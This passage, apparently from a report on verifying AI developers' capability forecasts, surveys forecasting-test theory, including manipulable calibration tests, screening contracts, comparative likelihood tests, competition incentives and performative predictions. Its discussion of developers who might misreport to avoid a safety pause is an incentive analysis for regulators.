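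A simple case shows how strange those sequences are. Suppose the theory gives rain a 50% chance every day. A flag requires the record to match the i-th sequence for k + i days. If the verifier lists the sequences in order of their last rainy day, those with their last rain on day ten occupy places 513 to 1,024. After ten days of weather ending in rain, matching one of them for long enough therefore takes a dry spell of at least 500 days. The theory fails only if such spells keep occurring, each more extreme than the last. If it actually rains independently on 90% of days, the 50% theory passes this test with certainty.

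The verifier can catch that error by adding a calibration test, and every uninformed strategy still fails the combined test on some sequences. But Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any finite list of processes that might govern the outcomes, an uninformed forecaster can choose a strategy that will almost certainly pass a fair test under every process on the list, so they do not claim that such a forecaster is likely to fail.

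The sequences in which the frequency of rain settles down to any value form a "small" set in the technical sense, because a long enough wet or dry spell can always disturb the frequency again. On "most" sequences, the frequency swings up and down forever. A verifier who expects fairly stable frequencies is therefore mainly interested in sequences that count as negligible in these theorems. Dekel and Feinberg show that under most processes a guesser fails in finite time, but the verifier cannot know in advance how long that will take, and no finite record proves that the forecaster is informed.

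### Letting some informed forecasters fail

A verifier can also use a test that is not fair in Sandroni's sense. For example, it can make its own forecasts and pass the developer only if the developer's forecasts do clearly better. If the verifier's forecasts are exactly right, an informed developer will state the same probabilities and fail.

A verifier can protect itself against uninformed forecasters by comparing their forecasts with its own. It lists the processes it considers possible, weights them by plausibility, and forecasts with the weighted average, updating the weights as outcomes arrive. Under the verifier's own beliefs, nobody can expect to beat these forecasts using past outcomes alone, so a forecaster who beats them by a wide margin probably has other information. Informed forecasters fail when their knowledge adds too little to what the verifier would have learned from the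 outcomes anyway. The processes for which this happens form a small set in the topological sense.

The protection depends on how accurate the verifier's beliefs are. If the verifier considers long runs of crossed thresholds unlikely and one occurs, a developer with some skill but no inside knowledge can win by noticing it.

### Restricting the theories

A third approach is to declare some theories inadmissible, but only some restrictions help. Olszewski and Sandroni show that requiring every probability to lie between 10% and 90% does not help. Requiring every probability to be either below 40% or above 60% can help, because it can rule out an honest reply to one of nature's strategies, and the minimax argument requires an honest reply to all of them. Suppose nature tosses a coin each day to choose between a 20% and an 80% chance of rain. The right answer for a forecaster who cannot see the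 toss is 50%, which is admissible under the first restriction but not the second.

More natural restrictions concern how outcomes develop over time. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test in which the forecaster names a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Someone who knows that the outcomes are independent draws with a fixed but unknown probability could promise, with 95% confidence, to predict the future frequency to within about three percentage points after 1,000 draws. Someone who knows nothing about the process has no basis for choosing a date. If the process belongs to a broad class that includes the standard models of statistics, informed forecasters pass the test and uninformed ones cannot manipulate it. No such test exists without that restriction.

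Pomatto asked which restrictions work in general. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) reports that he characterised the classes of theories for which a test can pass the true theory while rejecting the others and any mixture of them. The test must reject mixtures because a forecaster who draws a theory at random is in effect offering one.

If a test permits only a certain class of processes, an informed forecaster will fail it when the real process lies outside that class. This risk is substantial for AI capabilities because a new training method can change how often models cross thresholds. Frequencies from earlier quarters may then never become a good guide to later ones.

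### Making the strategy hard to compute

The minimax theorem shows that a winning strategy exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A forecaster who chooses from ten probabilities in each of 40 rounds can't feasibly search through every plan, because there are about 1.1 trillion histories to plan for and ten choices after each one.

Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra built a prequential test that uninformed forecasters can pass in principle, but only with very demanding calculations. This difficulty doesn't protect the tests a verifier would normally use, because uninformed forecasters can pass calibration tests with the simple two-tally rule, and Vovk and Shafer's method requires them to solve only one small game a day. The protection would also fail if someone found a faster way to do the calculations.

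### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing forecasters is the most practical way to build a test that an uninformed forecaster can't pass. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who can't see the toss says 50% every day. No test of this forecaster alone can find anything wrong, because to anyone who can't see the toss, the sequence of rainy and dry days looks exactly like flips of a fair coin. A test can expose the uninformed forecaster by comparing these forecasts with those of someone who sees the toss and says 90% or 10% accordingly.

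*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that multiplies together the probabilities each of two forecasters gave to what happened, then compares the products. Suppose that each day for ten days the informed forecaster gives one of two outcomes a 90% chance, and is right nine times, while the other forecaster always says 50%. The informed forecaster's product is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, and the other's is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The ratio is roughly 40 to 1, so a tester who started with even odds on which forecaster was informed would now be about 98% sure.

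Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the test can identify that forecaster to any desired precision within a fixed finite time that does not depend on the uninformed forecaster's strategy. The test may fail if the uninformed forecaster's numbers were close to the truth in all but a limited number of periods, but then the mistake does little harm. This guarantee is much stronger than the global category test's, and it uses only the forecasts the two actually issued.

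The test's weakness is that it assumes one of the forecasters is informed. Feinberg and Stewart object that if all the forecasters are uninformed and behaving strategically, the test will still favour one of them. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* gives a simple example in which the winner is wrong. A fair coin flip decides whether it rains each day, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of ten days, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by about 135 to 1. A tester who read this as proof of knowledge would be 99% confident in the first forecaster, whose forecasts were ten percentage points too high every day.

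Feinberg and Stewart's own test, cross-calibration, can fail every forecaster at once. It sorts occasions by the combination of forecasts and checks calibration within each combination. In the coin-toss example, the forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall. But on days when the other forecaster says 90%, it rains 90% of the time, so 50% is wrong. When two forecasters keep disagreeing by more than a rounding error, at least one must fail. An informed forecaster passes with probability one whatever the others do, and an uninformed one tested alongside it fails under all but a small set of processes.

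If no forecaster is informed, a slightly stricter version of the test still ensures that at most one of them passes, except on a small set of sequences. The stricter version can fail an informed forecaster when the true probabilities approach the boundary between two intervals. It also requires that the forecasters don't coordinate. If they did, they could all issue the same randomised forecasts, and the test would reduce to ordinary calibration.

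Kavaler and Smorodinsky set three conditions for any reasonable test that compares forecasters. It should ignore the forecasters' identities, never rank an uninformed forecaster above one who knows the truth, and give each forecaster some chance of winning when events occur that only that forecaster thought possible. Only one test meets all three conditions, apart from differences that have zero probability, and it uses the long-run likelihood ratio. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version sometimes picks the wrong forecaster. Cross-calibration never does, but it sometimes fails to pick one when it should.

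The unique test must also sometimes give no verdict. If two forecasters disagree about the first day and agree forever after, no record can settle which of them was right. For finite records, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* therefore replaces the verdict with a score between 0 and 1, equal to one forecaster's likelihood divided by the sum of both forecasters' likelihoods. The score identifies an informed forecaster within a fixed number of days on which the two forecasts differ noticeably.

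### Calibeating

Comparison works because it rewards a forecaster for telling occasions apart, which is what refinement measures. Foster and Hart make the same point with a procedure they call calibeating, which uses someone else's forecasts to produce new ones. In the long run, the new forecasts' Brier score is at least as good as the original's refinement, so they beat the original by at least the original forecaster's calibration error.

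The simplest version needs only a running average. Whenever the original forecaster says 90%, the calibeater instead states how often the event happened on earlier occasions when that forecaster said 90%. The forecaster in the earlier example said 90% for four thresholds and 10% for six, when the true frequencies were 75% and 0%. Over many similar quarters, the calibeater would learn to say 75% and 0%, and its Brier score would approach 0.075, compared with the original forecaster's 0.09. Relabelling the forecasts in hindsight makes the same correction, but the calibeater makes it as the forecasts arrive, without knowing anything about AI.

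So anybody can add good calibration to anybody else's forecasts. The calibeater has to take the sorting from the original forecaster, so a verifier looking for expertise should examine the sorting. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes the procedure as a way to quantify and preserve forecasting expertise.

An uninformed forecaster can also pass a refinement test by never repeating a number. Saying 30.1%, then 30.2%, then 30.3% puts every occasion in its own bin. Outcomes can't vary within a bin of one, so the refinement score is zero, the best possible. The verifier can prevent this by fixing a few broad bins in advance. It should also compare the score with what anyone could achieve from the public record, because if crossings come in runs, a forecaster who only repeats last quarter's results will sort thresholds better than chance.

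Calibeating is also slow. The extra error in the simple method shrinks in proportion to (ln t)/t, where t is the number of forecasts. That quantity is 0.09 after 40 forecasts, as large as the whole Brier score in the example, and falls to about 0.001 after 10,000.

The choice of scoring rule matters more for calibeating than for calibration. Foster and Hart proved in 2026 that a forecaster whose ordinary calibration error goes to zero is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. They also give an example in which one forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper rule. The running-average method avoids this problem for all proper rules that change smoothly with the forecast. It also works with several forecasters at once. The verifier groups occasions by the combination of forecasts, as in cross-calibration, and in the long run its own forecasts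 score at least as well as each forecaster's would after correction.

### Forty forecasts a year

Sandroni's theorem applies to short records as well as long ones. If a verifier with 40 outcomes publishes a pass mark that every informed developer can meet, an uninformed developer can meet it too, given time to react to each outcome. The tests that screen out uninformed forecasters are harder to use on a short record. The global category test sets no date by which an uninformed forecaster must fail. Cross-calibration with two forecasters and ten intervals each has 100 combinations, so most would never occur in a year of 40 forecasts. Using two intervals each would leave four combinations, with about ten forecasts in each.

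A verifier can reach a verdict on this scale by comparing likelihoods. Suppose half the thresholds have a 50% chance of being crossed and half have a 10% chance, and the developer knows which are which. The verifier enters a rival forecast of 30% for every threshold. If the outcomes are independent, the likelihood ratio in the developer's favour grows by about 11% per forecast on average and reaches 20 to 1 after about 30 forecasts, which takes three quarters of a year. If 30% were the right answer for every threshold, an honest developer would also forecast 30% and gain no lead, so failing to beat the rival forecast is not evidence of bad faith.

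Winning the comparison doesn't show that the developer's numbers are right, either. Suppose the developer had said 60% where the true chance was 50%, and 5% where it was 10%. It would still typically reach 20 to 1 after about 37 forecasts. Winning shows that the developer can tell more likely crossings from less likely ones, which a constant forecast can't do.

A second forecaster with its own evidence would be harder to beat than a constant forecast of 30%. Both forecasters should submit their numbers under seal and at the same time, because one who sees the other's numbers first can copy them. The second forecaster also has to be independent of the developer. An outside evaluator who relies on the developer's estimates will mostly agree with them, and neither a likelihood ratio nor cross-calibration can reveal an error that both forecasters share.

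## Do proper scoring rules separate the informed from the uninformed?

Proper scoring rules don't separate the informed from the uninformed. They give forecasters a reason to state their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are based on. Suppose one developer has a hunch that its next model has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold, and another has months of test results pointing to 30%. Both expect to score best by saying 30%, and if they do, they get the same score for the same outcome.

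A payment based on the Brier score can't attract every informed developer without also attracting uninformed ones. Suppose a verifier offers a fixed sum minus the Brier penalty. A developer who knows the true probability p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. A developer who knows nothing can say 50% and receive a penalty of exactly 0.25 whatever happens. So if the fixed sum is large enough to attract a developer who knows that p is 50%, it also covers the penalty of one who knows nothing.

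### Why contracts fail to screen

A screening contract is a payment scheme that informed forecasters accept and uninformed ones refuse. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) proved that no such contract exists, even under assumptions that favor screening. They assumed that informed forecasters always tell the truth, that the verifier is willing to pay a lot, and that uninformed forecasters are so cautious that they accept only if they expect at least to break even whatever the true probability is.

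One of their examples shows how screening fails. The contract pays the following amounts for two of the possible announcements:

| Announcement | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 49% | −1.14 | 1.34 |

An informed forecaster expects to gain at least 0.1 from this contract, whatever the true probability. A cautious uninformed forecaster also accepts the contract, because it can toss a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 50%. Its expected payment is then about 0.1 whether or not the event happens, whereas any fixed announcement would lose money in one of the two cases.

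The general proof uses the same minimax argument that shows uninformed forecasters can pass fair tests, but replaces the chance of passing with the expected payment. Since informed forecasters expect to gain whatever the true probability is, some randomised announcement gives an uninformed forecaster an expected gain whatever the true probability is. The result also holds for long sequences of outcomes if payments are bounded and the forecaster values later payments less than earlier ones.

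In their later paper on the global category test, Olszewski and Sandroni describe a contract that screens out the cautious forecaster. It pays a reward for delivering a theory and imposes a larger penalty if the theory ever fails the test. Since every randomised strategy fails on some sequences, a forecaster who assumes the worst refuses the contract, though a less pessimistic one may accept it. The test also has no deadline, so the penalty may arrive arbitrarily late, and it deters only a forecaster who minds a distant penalty as much as an immediate one.

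Moshe Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2011 that a verifier can also screen out uninformed forecasters if it knows that some probabilities are impossible. Suppose everyone knows that the true probability is either 20% or 80%, and that the two are equally likely. An informed forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 in either case. An uninformed forecaster's best option is to say 50%, for a penalty of 0.25. A contract that pays 0.20 minus the penalty therefore attracts only the informed forecaster. It stops working if 50% is also a possible true probability, because a forecaster who knew that the probability was 50% would refuse it too.

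### Paying for the ability to find out

These results assume that an expert already knows the probabilities, but Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023, revised December 2026) treats expertise as the ability to find out more. They cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where the people who revised their forecasts most often started out no more accurate than others but looked up more information and improved over time.

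Under their contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Only an informed forecaster can do some research after accepting the contract and before naming an outcome.

In their example, an event has a probability of either 75% or 25%, and nobody knows which. A pilot study identifies the correct probability three times out of four. Without the study, a forecaster who considers the two probabilities equally likely incurs the penalty half the time, whichever outcome they name. With the study, the forecaster names the outcome that the study suggests is less likely. That outcome occurs with probability ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾ = 3/8, so the study reduces the chance of a penalty from 1/2 to 3/8.

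Suppose the pilot study costs $1 million, and the verifier sets the payment at $7.5 million and the penalty at $16 million. The informed forecaster expects to pay $6 million in penalties and $1 million for the study, leaving a profit of $0.5 million. An uninformed forecaster with the same initial beliefs expects to pay $8 million in penalties and so to lose $0.5 million, so it refuses the offer. Tossing a coin to decide which outcome to name doesn't help, because it also leads to a penalty half the time.

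But an uninformed forecaster with a firmer opinion will accept the contract. If it believes that the event has a 60% chance, it names the other outcome, expects to pay $6.4 million, and still expects a profit of $1.1 million. Only uninformed forecasters who put the probability between about 47% and 53% will decline. Raising the payment and the penalty together widens this range, but never beyond 37.5% to 62.5%, while beliefs in the example can run from 25% to 75%.

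Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can turn away all uninformed forecasters without also turning away informed ones. If forecasters would expect to lose money on a contract under every belief an uninformed forecaster could hold, they would also expect to lose money under every belief an informed one could reach by doing research. Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that if informed forecasters can't do research, every uninformed forecaster would accept any contract that all informed ones accept, which restates the 2007 result.

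The positive result requires that the forecaster care only about its expected payment and that the verifier be able to set a large enough penalty, which in this example means more than eight times the cost of the study. The verifier therefore needs an upper limit on what research costs and a lower limit on how much it helps. If the study might cost any amount, no single contract works. The result still holds if an uninformed forecaster can do some research of its own, as long as this reduces its chance of a penalty by sufficiently less than the informed forecaster's research does.

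The theorem also requires a gap around 50% in the possible probabilities. If the true probability could be 50%, an informed forecaster who was almost sure of this would learn nothing useful from a study. The verifier would have to pay enough to cover a penalty half the time, and uninformed forecasters would accept that payment too. For similar reasons, the theorem doesn't apply when everyone agrees that the event is less than 50% likely, as they may for many dangerous capabilities. A penalty that differs between the two outcomes might solve this, but the theorem covers only equal penalties.

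A verifier could instead pay for evidence directly. *Brave New Data* (2026) studies a buyer who wants an expert to search for evidence but can't see how hard or in which direction the expert searches. The best contract in that model offers the same discovery bonus to experts who report different initial beliefs.

Verifiers can also screen forecasters by making them compete. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019), each of two forecasters receives the rival's Brier penalty minus its own, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster expects to earn at least the bonus, because nobody can expect a better score than someone who knows the true probability. If an uninformed forecaster thinks the probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, its safest announcement is 50%. But if the truth is 20% and the rival knows it, the uninformed forecaster's expected penalty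 is 0.09 higher than the rival's. With a bonus of 0.05, it would expect to lose 0.04, so a sufficiently cautious forecaster refuses to take part.

This contract works even with a single event, and the verifier doesn't need to know that either forecaster is informed. But it depends on the uninformed forecaster worrying that its rival is informed. Two uninformed developers who agree to give the same number will both collect the bonus every time.

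### Prizes for the best score

A forecaster who wants the best score in a group has different incentives from one who wants a good score. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken by a random draw. If they all say 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one says 61% instead, it wins if the event happens, which by its own estimate is a 60% chance. Even saying 59% would give it a 40% chance, because it would win if the event didn't happen.

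In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that two forecasters who care about beating each other as well as about their own scores typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A regulator that gave lighter oversight to the developer with the best forecasting record would create the same incentive.

Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a machine learning contest platform. He said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that prizes for the top few places in tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, encourage people to distort their probabilities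 and withhold information.

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a forecasting tournament may not be an especially good forecaster. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

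This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. The scores of less accurate forecasters vary more. Most of them do worse, but when there are many, a few will score better because their errors happen to point towards what occurred. For example, if every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster's total penalty over 100 questions is exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question has an expected penalty of 26, but still beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time.

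The effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters who read the same news will often err in the same direction. Comparisons between two forecasters are more reliable. In his model, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points has a 78% chance of beating one with a typical error of 15 points.

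Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best policy unless it picks the winner partly at random. They propose a lottery called ELF. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. A contestant can't affect the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score, which requires honesty.

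In the example with ten forecasters, saying 61% instead of 60% now lowers the tenth forecaster's chance of winning, but only by 0.001 percentage points. The lottery also favours skill only slightly. No contestant's chance of winning can exceed twice an equal share, so the best of ten wins at most 20% of the time.

A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but this can take very many events. In the earlier example, a developer who knows which thresholds have a 50% chance and which have a 10% chance competes against a constant forecast of 30%. The developer's expected score is better by 0.04, so the developer wins each lottery with probability 52%. The developer would need about 1,700 events to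 have a 95% chance of winning overall, compared with about 30 for the likelihood ratio to reach 20 to 1.

### Forecasts that trigger a pause

People ask for forecasts so they can act on them, and the forecaster may care which action they take. Suppose a developer who states a probability of 5% or more that a model has some dangerous capability must pause work on the model, at a cost of C. The developer believes the probability is 10%. To reward accuracy, the verifier pays the developer K times a Brier-type score, which is 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability.

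Saying 4.9% instead of 10% avoids the pause but reduces the developer's expected reward by K × (0.10 − 0.049)², or about 0.0026K. Honesty therefore pays only if K is at least about 385 times C, the cost of the pause. If the pause costs $10 million, K has to be at least about $3.85 billion.

With a smaller K, the developer will understate any belief that exceeds 5% by less than about √(C/K). If K is 100 times C, this margin is ten percentage points, so a developer who believes the probability is 14% will still report just under 5%. A verifier who sees a report of 4.9% can then infer only that the developer's belief is below 15%.

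The verifier can make the contract cheaper by charging a fixed fee, but the developer's income would still swing widely depending on whether the event happens. With K at 385 times C, an honest report of 10% earns about 308C more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. The logarithmic rule can deter this kind of understatement with a multiplier of only about 46, which reduces the swing to about 101C. That is still about $1 billion if the pause costs $10 million.

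Swings also matter because many forecasters dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for a forecaster that cares only about its average payment may not be proper for others. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus the squared error, and its satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If it believes the event has a 10% chance, its best report is about 17%, because the higher report raises its payment if the event happens. The verifier can correct for this if it knows how the forecaster values money. If not, it can use the score as the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, since everyone prefers a higher chance of winning.

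It would be simpler to remove the developer's stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by paying a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Similarly, the verifier could compensate the developer for the cost of any pause. Even a small reward for accuracy would then be enough to encourage honest reporting.

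However, the verifier has to know how much the pause costs, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier shows that partial knowledge still helps. If the verifier knows that the cost is between $9.5 million and $10.5 million, and compensates the developer on that basis, the developer can gain at most $1 million by misreporting. K then needs to be about $385 million, a tenth of what it was. Keeping the 5% limit secret would also reduce the temptation to misreport, but wouldn't remove it.

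The problem becomes much harder if the developer's stake is private. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves that if at least two different stakes are possible at every forecast, a scheme that collects only a forecast can always make honesty optimal only if the decision does not depend on that forecast.

To see why, suppose two developers have the same belief but different pause costs. If both report honestly, they receive the same payments, so the gap between their payoffs is the difference in their costs times the chance of a pause. For honesty to be optimal, each developer's payoff must change with its belief at a rate that depends only on the payments. Because both receive the same payments, the gap must be the same at every forecast, and so must the chance of a pause.

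Cowgill avoids this result by asking about the stake as well. In his main example, a manager knows how much she would gain from an expansion and how likely demand is to be high. The firm lets her choose to expand, but she pays a penalty if demand turns out to be low. A verifier could similarly let a developer skip the pause if it agrees to pay $200 million should the dangerous event then happen. If the pause would cost the developer $10 million, it would skip it only if it thought the probability was below 5%. But a developer facing a $50 million cost would skip it at any probability below 25%. The scheme also requires the developer to be able to pay the penalty, which it may not be after a catastrophe.

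### Forecasters who influence the outcome

Scoring rule theory usually assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts, but a developer chooses how to train and test its model, and other people may react to the developer's forecasts.

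Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Its readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because each leads to a run with the probability it states. A forecast of 100% is inaccurate, because it leads to a 94.6% chance of a run, but its expected Brier penalty is only 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the forecast of 10%. A forecaster who cared only about its score would announce that a run was certain and very probably cause one.

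When a forecast can affect the outcome, an accurate forecast may not score best. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. If the forecast has only a limited effect on a yes-or-no event, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they want. This is impossible with three or more outcomes.

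Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a developer forecasts the chance of a dangerous event and has to add safeguards if it states 10% or more. The safeguards reduce the chance from 20% to 5%. Any forecast below 10% is then too low, and any forecast of 10% or more is too high. The developer gets its best expected score by stating exactly 10%, although it believes the probability will then be 5%.

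The verifier can instead ask for two forecasts, 20% without safeguards and 5% with them. But only one of the two will ever be tested. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecaster who wants to look accurate has an incentive to steer the decision towards the action with the most predictable result. He shows that this incentive disappears if several forecasters compete and one's gain is always another's loss.

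A forecaster can also act directly to make its forecast come true. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch could encourage sabotage. The large rewards needed to keep a developer honest about a pause make this problem worse. A developer who has put a 90% probability on the model crossing the threshold earns 0.8K more if it does, so the developer has a reason to push the model across.

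The verifier can remove that incentive by adding a payment of K whenever the event doesn't happen. This payment doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule remains proper, and the developer never gains from causing the event. But the payment is expensive. Shi and colleagues show that with many forecasters, preventing harmful incentives can multiply the total cost by roughly the number of forecasters.

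The extra payment also gives the developer more reason to make sure that nobody observes the event. It could do this by making the model safer or by testing it less thoroughly. Both earn the same score, so the verifier must check how the developer ran the tests. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to the usual model of scoring, such as a subpoena for the documents behind a suspicious figure. It finds that strictly proper rules still fail to deter manipulation in this setting, but that a simple class of other rules does deter it.

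## Can an informed forecaster look better calibrated by misreporting?

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often lower its calibration error by misstating them, because calibration error, unlike the Brier score, is not proper. Its refinement then worsens by more than its calibration improves, but a verifier who looks only at calibration won't see this.

### Hedging in a short record

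The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that, over a short run of forecasts, a calibration score gives forecasters an incentive to set aside what they know about particular cases and state the frequency in some larger, more predictable group.

The developer in the earlier example knows that five of its ten thresholds each have a 50% chance of being crossed and the other five each have a 10% chance, all independently. If it reports these probabilities, its expected calibration error K is 0.034, because the frequency among only five events usually differs from the true probability. If it reports 30% for all ten, random variation averages out over ten events instead of five, and the expected error falls to 0.017. But its expected Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.21.

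Pooling the forecasts like this also carries no risk. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every forecast with the average of them all never increases a forecaster's error under any of the standard calibration measures, whatever the outcomes. This is because overestimates cancel underestimates once the forecasts share a bin.

The effect is most extreme when the honest forecaster never repeats a number and the tester doesn't group nearby forecasts. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, each honest forecast is the only one in its bin, and the average distance between forecast and outcome is about 48 percentage points, however long the record. Someone who always says 50% has an expected error of about 1.3 points after 1,000 forecasts. Always saying 51%, which is slightly above the true average, gives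 an expected error of about 1.5 points.

### Cancelling bad luck

A forecaster who sees outcomes as they arrive can do better than pooling. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example in which an informed forecaster can always reach a calibration error of exactly zero by lying. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, arrange it in three blocks. With 300 occasions, the blocks might be:

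- 100 flips of a fair coin
- 100 events that certainly won't happen
- 100 events that certainly will

The forecaster knows all this in advance. If it is honest, it says 50%, then 0%, then 100%. The number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four, so suppose it is 54. The honest forecaster is then off by four percentage points on a third of its forecasts and has no error on the rest.

A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin flips. When it sees 54 heads, it keeps saying 50% for the first eight events of the second block, although it knows they can't happen. It has then said 50% for 108 events, and exactly half of them, 54, happened. If there had been 46 heads, it would instead have said 50% for eight certain events in the third block.

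| Forecaster | Number of 50% forecasts | Events among them | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 54 | 1.3 points | 0.083 |
| Strategic | 108 | 54 | 0 | 0.090 |

In Haghtalab and colleagues' original version, the three kinds of event alternate, so the forecaster can offset each miss within two rounds. A developer could do something similar if it already knew from internal tests that its next model would cross some of the thresholds on a later list.

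### Which measures fail

A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. Haghtalab and colleagues found examples showing that none of the common calibration measures is truthful. The table gives total errors over T forecasts.

| Measure | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration error | Proportional to T | 0 |
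| Smooth calibration error, calibration distance | At least of order √T | 0 |
| U-calibration error | At least of order √T | Bounded, however large T is |

U-calibration measures the most that anyone could lose by acting on the forecasts instead of on the single probability that would have been best over the whole record.

A forecaster can benefit from misreporting even when no outcome is close to certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if the outcomes are also independent, the honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like √T, while some dishonest strategy keeps it to a power of log T.

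Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they fail another requirement for calibration measures, which is to be both complete and sound. A measure is complete if a calibrated forecaster's average error approaches zero as the record grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's does not. The Brier score is sound but not complete, because someone who correctly says 50% for fair coin flips scores 0.25 on every flip.

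### Scoring a random half

Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to calculate smooth calibration error on a random subset of the record. The verifier tosses a coin for each occasion and keeps those where it lands heads. The final score, which they call the subsampled smooth calibration error, is the average error over all possible subsets.

In the three-block example, the strategic forecaster balanced its 108 forecasts exactly, but a random half of them will usually be out of balance. With subsampling, its expected total error is about 2.1 events, against about 2.8 for the honest forecaster. Without subsampling, the figures were zero and four. Misreporting still lowers the expected error slightly, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any forecaster could achieve. The measure is also complete and sound.

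This guarantee assumes that the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. Suppose an opponent chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster says 0% on the first day, the opponent makes every later event impossible, and otherwise the opponent tosses fair coins. An honest forecaster says 50% and faces coin tosses throughout, while one who says 0% every day has almost no error. Haghtalab and colleagues call this opponent highly contrived, though milder versions arise whenever people react to a forecast.

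Subsampling doesn't help a verifier tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones either, because an uninformed forecaster can keep its total error to the order of √T without randomising, as it can with smooth calibration.

### Exaggerated uncertainty and sudden jumps

Subsampling deters forecasters from misreporting to offset earlier errors. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) found two other incentives to misreport under U-calibration, and subsampling doesn't remove either of them.

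U-calibration error can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Suppose a forecaster says 49.9% for 100 events that all happen and 50.1% for 100 that don't. Moving every forecast to 50% would make the record perfectly calibrated. But with the original forecasts, somebody who acts whenever the probability exceeds 50% would make the wrong choice every time.

An honest forecaster can be forced into this position. Suppose the true probability starts at 50%, then rises slightly after each event and falls after each non-event, with each step half the size of the last. It might go from 50% (event) to 50.5% (no event), 50.25% (no event), 50.125% (event) and then 50.1875%. An event followed every probability below the final value and none of those above it. The honest forecaster's total error is proportional to T, while a forecaster who ignores the small changes and always says 50% has an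 error of order √T.

Qiao and Zhao prove that any complete measure that limits decision-makers' losses in this way has a similar flaw. But the example requires probabilities that respond to past outcomes with extreme precision, and adding a little random noise to those probabilities removes most of the problem.

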